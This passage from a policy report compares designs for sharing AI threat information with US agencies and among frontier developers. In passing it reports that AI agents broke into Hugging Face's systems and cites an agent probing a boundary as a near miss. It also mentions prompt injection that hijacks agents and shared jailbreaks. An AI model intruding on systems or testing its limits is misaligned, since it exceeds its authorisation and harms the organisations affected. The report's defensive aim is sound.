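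The two accounts differ on who should benefit from liability relief. Reuters describes relief for infrastructure operators such as banks and energy companies, while Bloomberg's source described it as a way to get AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* states the idea more narrowly, saying that regulators should hold back when a company suffers an attack because AI overwhelmed its defences, since protections that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough.

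Under Geller's version, the relief might not help Lab A. The attacker stole its checkpoint with a fake sign-in page and a researcher's password, which criminals could do long before AI, so Lab A would struggle to prove that AI was responsible. Hugging Face has a much better claim, because AI agents broke into its systems. OpenAI would get nothing for the same incident because its agents were the attackers, yet the government most wants to hear quickly from a lab in that position.

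The relief would also be weaker than a law. Regulators could ignore the task force's encouragement or change their minds after the 12 months. Shareholders, customers and state attorneys general could still sue. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the officials discussed possible approaches but did not adopt a rule or create new protection.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases and is the department's main contact with the White House group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). One of the White House group's three subcommittees deals with law enforcement. A developer's lawyer could reasonably ask whether a report to Michael's system would reach prosecutors. The Justice Department task force will also write guidance on prosecuting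 unlawful conduct involving AI and on judging companies' compliance measures. If that guidance gave credit for prompt reports, it might reassure companies more than a temporary pause by regulators.

On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed the September accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern each company's control of its own models and do not require companies to warn one another.

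The task force has 120 days to make recommendations. The deadline falls on 1 February 2027 if the count starts with Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if it starts with the adoption of the charter.

### Where the center's work has gone

By December the government had divided among several bodies much of what a single center might have done.

| Function | Who is responsible | Last known position |
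|---|---|---|
| Collecting software flaws that AI finds | The Treasury, CISA and the War Department, through Gold Eagle | Started in July 2026 |
| Giving threat intelligence to AI developers | The War and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | Partnerships due by 3 October 2026, with no duty to announce them |
| Collecting developers' incident reports | Michael, for the White House task force | In design |
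| Holding confidential meetings with companies | DHS, through ANCHOR-CI | In development in February 2026 |
| Sharing AI threat information across infrastructure sectors | DHS, through the AI-ISAC | A draft memo in February 2026 |

DHS is responsible only for the last two rows and, through CISA, for part of the first. The administration gave other departments the lead on threat intelligence for developers after proposing a center under DHS, which makes the AI-ISAC less likely to become the main channel between developers and the government.

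The functions could still work together. An analyst who sees a report of an intrusion at one lab could check it against intelligence about the group responsible, if the agencies let the analyst see both. There could also be gaps, because Michael's system will collect reports for the government and the task force has not said whether other developers would receive a version of them, though in November he discussed standards for sharing cybersecurity information as well as for reporting incidents. If one system serves both purposes, developers may write their warnings as carefully as they write reports to a regulator, as the Frontier Model Forum fears.

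### The rival designs

Andersen did not describe the options in his memo, but people outside the government have put forward several.

The most natural reading of the Action Plan is **a center for infrastructure operators that use AI**. Its members would be organisations such as hospitals, banks and power companies, and they would warn each other about malicious models, hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, and attacks in which criminals use AI. A hospital and an electricity company can run the same AI model, but they normally belong to different centers, so a warning may take time to pass between them. AI developers could contribute, but mostly as suppliers. A developer whose model weights were stolen would be unlikely to send the details to thousands of organisations that have no weights to protect.

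In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne recommend a center for developers, data-center operators and security agencies. Including data-center operators would fill a gap in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, because they can see activity that a developer can't. In the theft at Lab A, the attacker moved the checkpoint between two accounts at one cloud provider. The provider could check whether any other customer's files had gone to the same account, and could freeze it while the files were still there. Lab A and Lab B can only search their own records. The Forum already has some of this knowledge because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both developers and cloud providers, but it doesn't include the smaller companies that rent out computers for AI.

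In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center". In the United States, a fusion center is usually an office where staff from several agencies combine and analyse their information. She starts from a model's dangerous hacking ability, which led Anthropic to slow the model's release, rather than from a break-in at a developer. Officials would need quick access to what a developer had learned about its own unreleased model, and that information is more commercially sensitive than an attacker's address.

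IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing center, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government doesn't need to create a new center for AI, because AI is one of many tools that attackers use and phishing, for example, has no center of its own. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in dedicated groups, as do centers in other sectors, and they all exchange information through a national council. IT-ISAC also argues that nothing now prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about AI-driven threats.

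The IT-ISAC would lose influence to a new center, but its last point is strong, because a new organisation would not make an agency release what it prefers to keep secret. The comparison with phishing works for criminals who use AI against a bank but is less convincing for attacks on AI itself. Every company faces phishing, while only a few have frontier model weights or accounts that distillers want to harvest, and those few need to discuss these in more detail than a general center's members would find useful.

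**A larger Frontier Model Forum.** The Forum already plans to try sharing with non-members. It might add SpaceX and Nvidia, which signed the September accord but do not take part in the Forum's exchange. Amazon and Microsoft take part in the exchange but did not sign the accord. The signatories and the exchange's participants together total eight companies, the same number that the big banks and the carriers each chose for their own groups.

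On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would confidentially report incidents with AI systems, including near misses, and notify affected organisations in good time. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge, and then publish lessons and tests for others. The alliance asked the public to help write the rules, so the design could change.

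SAFE's best idea is sharing near misses. Krell's example is an agent that probes a boundary and fails. No company has to disclose such an attempt, but it shows other companies what their own agents may try. The weakness is that a company must recognise the near miss, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face breach, and then choose to report it.

### Members, formats and money

Supporters of these designs have published little about formats or funding, so the last two columns are mostly inferred from what similar bodies do.

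| Design | Members | Likely data format | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for infrastructure operators | Companies in every sector that use AI | STIX, with ATLAS techniques | The federal budget at first, then perhaps dues |
| Developers, data centers and agencies | Few companies, all with weights or computers to protect | STIX for indicators, documents for intelligence summaries | Companies, while agencies pay their own staff |
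| Existing centers | Whoever belongs now | The feeds and reports that each center already sends | Current members |
| Larger Frontier Model Forum | Six developers now, more if admitted | Whatever fields the members agree on | Member companies |
| SAFE | Makers and users of open and proprietary AI | Written reviews, tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies | Alliance members or sponsors |

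The choice of format matters less than it may seem, because STIX can carry an attacker's address under any of these designs and none has yet added the fields STIX lacks for attacks on AI. SAFE's plan to publish tests may be more useful for jailbreaks and agents, because another company can run a test on its own system without first translating a record.

Funding is a serious weakness of the center for infrastructure operators. If it had to start charging when federal funding ran out, it could lose members, as the Multi-State center did. A hospital that already pays dues to one sector center may not want to pay a second for warnings about AI. Frontier developers can afford dues, so a center for them would not need federal money.

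### How each design handles the three obstacles

| Design | Competition | Liability | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for infrastructure operators | Little conflict among operators, but developers would hold back | Good protection for reports to DHS, if they go through the official channel | Unclassified warnings only, for most members |
| Developers, data centers and agencies | Needs strict limits on use | Mixed, because agencies are present | Best prospects |
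| Existing centers | Tested rules, but few frontier developers to apply them to | Tested contracts | Existing routes for sensitive information |
| Larger Frontier Model Forum | An agreement exists, though antitrust doubts remain | Depends on private contracts and the 2015 Act | No special access |
| SAFE | Independent governance, but over 120 organisations | Confidential, but other legal duties still apply | No special access |

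Sharing warnings with DHS has a legal advantage, because the 2015 Act's protections for privilege and against regulatory use cover warnings sent to the government but not those sent between companies. Members of a DHS-led center could receive these protections if their submissions counted as sharing through the department's official channel. DHS would have to settle that in writing, since a center merely associated with the department might not qualify.

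Legal risk is only part of the problem, because carriers in the Communications ISAC had legal protections and still wrote more cautiously when agencies were reading. This is the main objection to Banerjee and Aarne's design. One answer is for companies to talk among themselves and meet with the agencies separately, as C2 ISAC plans to do. The agencies would learn of an attack later, but probably in more detail.

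That design would work best for classified intelligence. Agencies that learn of a planned attack need to know whom to call, and a standing group of security chiefs from developers and data centers would give them a short list of people, some with clearances, who could immediately say whether a tear line was useful. The group would work only if the NSA belonged to it. The Action Plan does not list the NSA among the AI-ISAC's partners, and the agencies it does list are better placed to distribute intelligence than to collect it.

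The Forum is best placed to handle competition because its members already have rules for using each other's warnings. But existing members would have to trust each new member, another rival, with working jailbreaks. The Forum could let new members exchange attackers' addresses and accounts first, and jailbreaks later.

The IT-ISAC's proposal could be combined with the others. An existing center could host a group of AI developers, as FS-ISAC did for the eight big banks, with its own entry criteria and separate channels. Developers would get analysts, secure systems and standard contracts without waiting for a memo, and the host could turn their findings into warnings for its other members. It is uncertain whether the developers would accept. They have built their own exchange, and an outside host would see some of the information they have so far shared only with one another.
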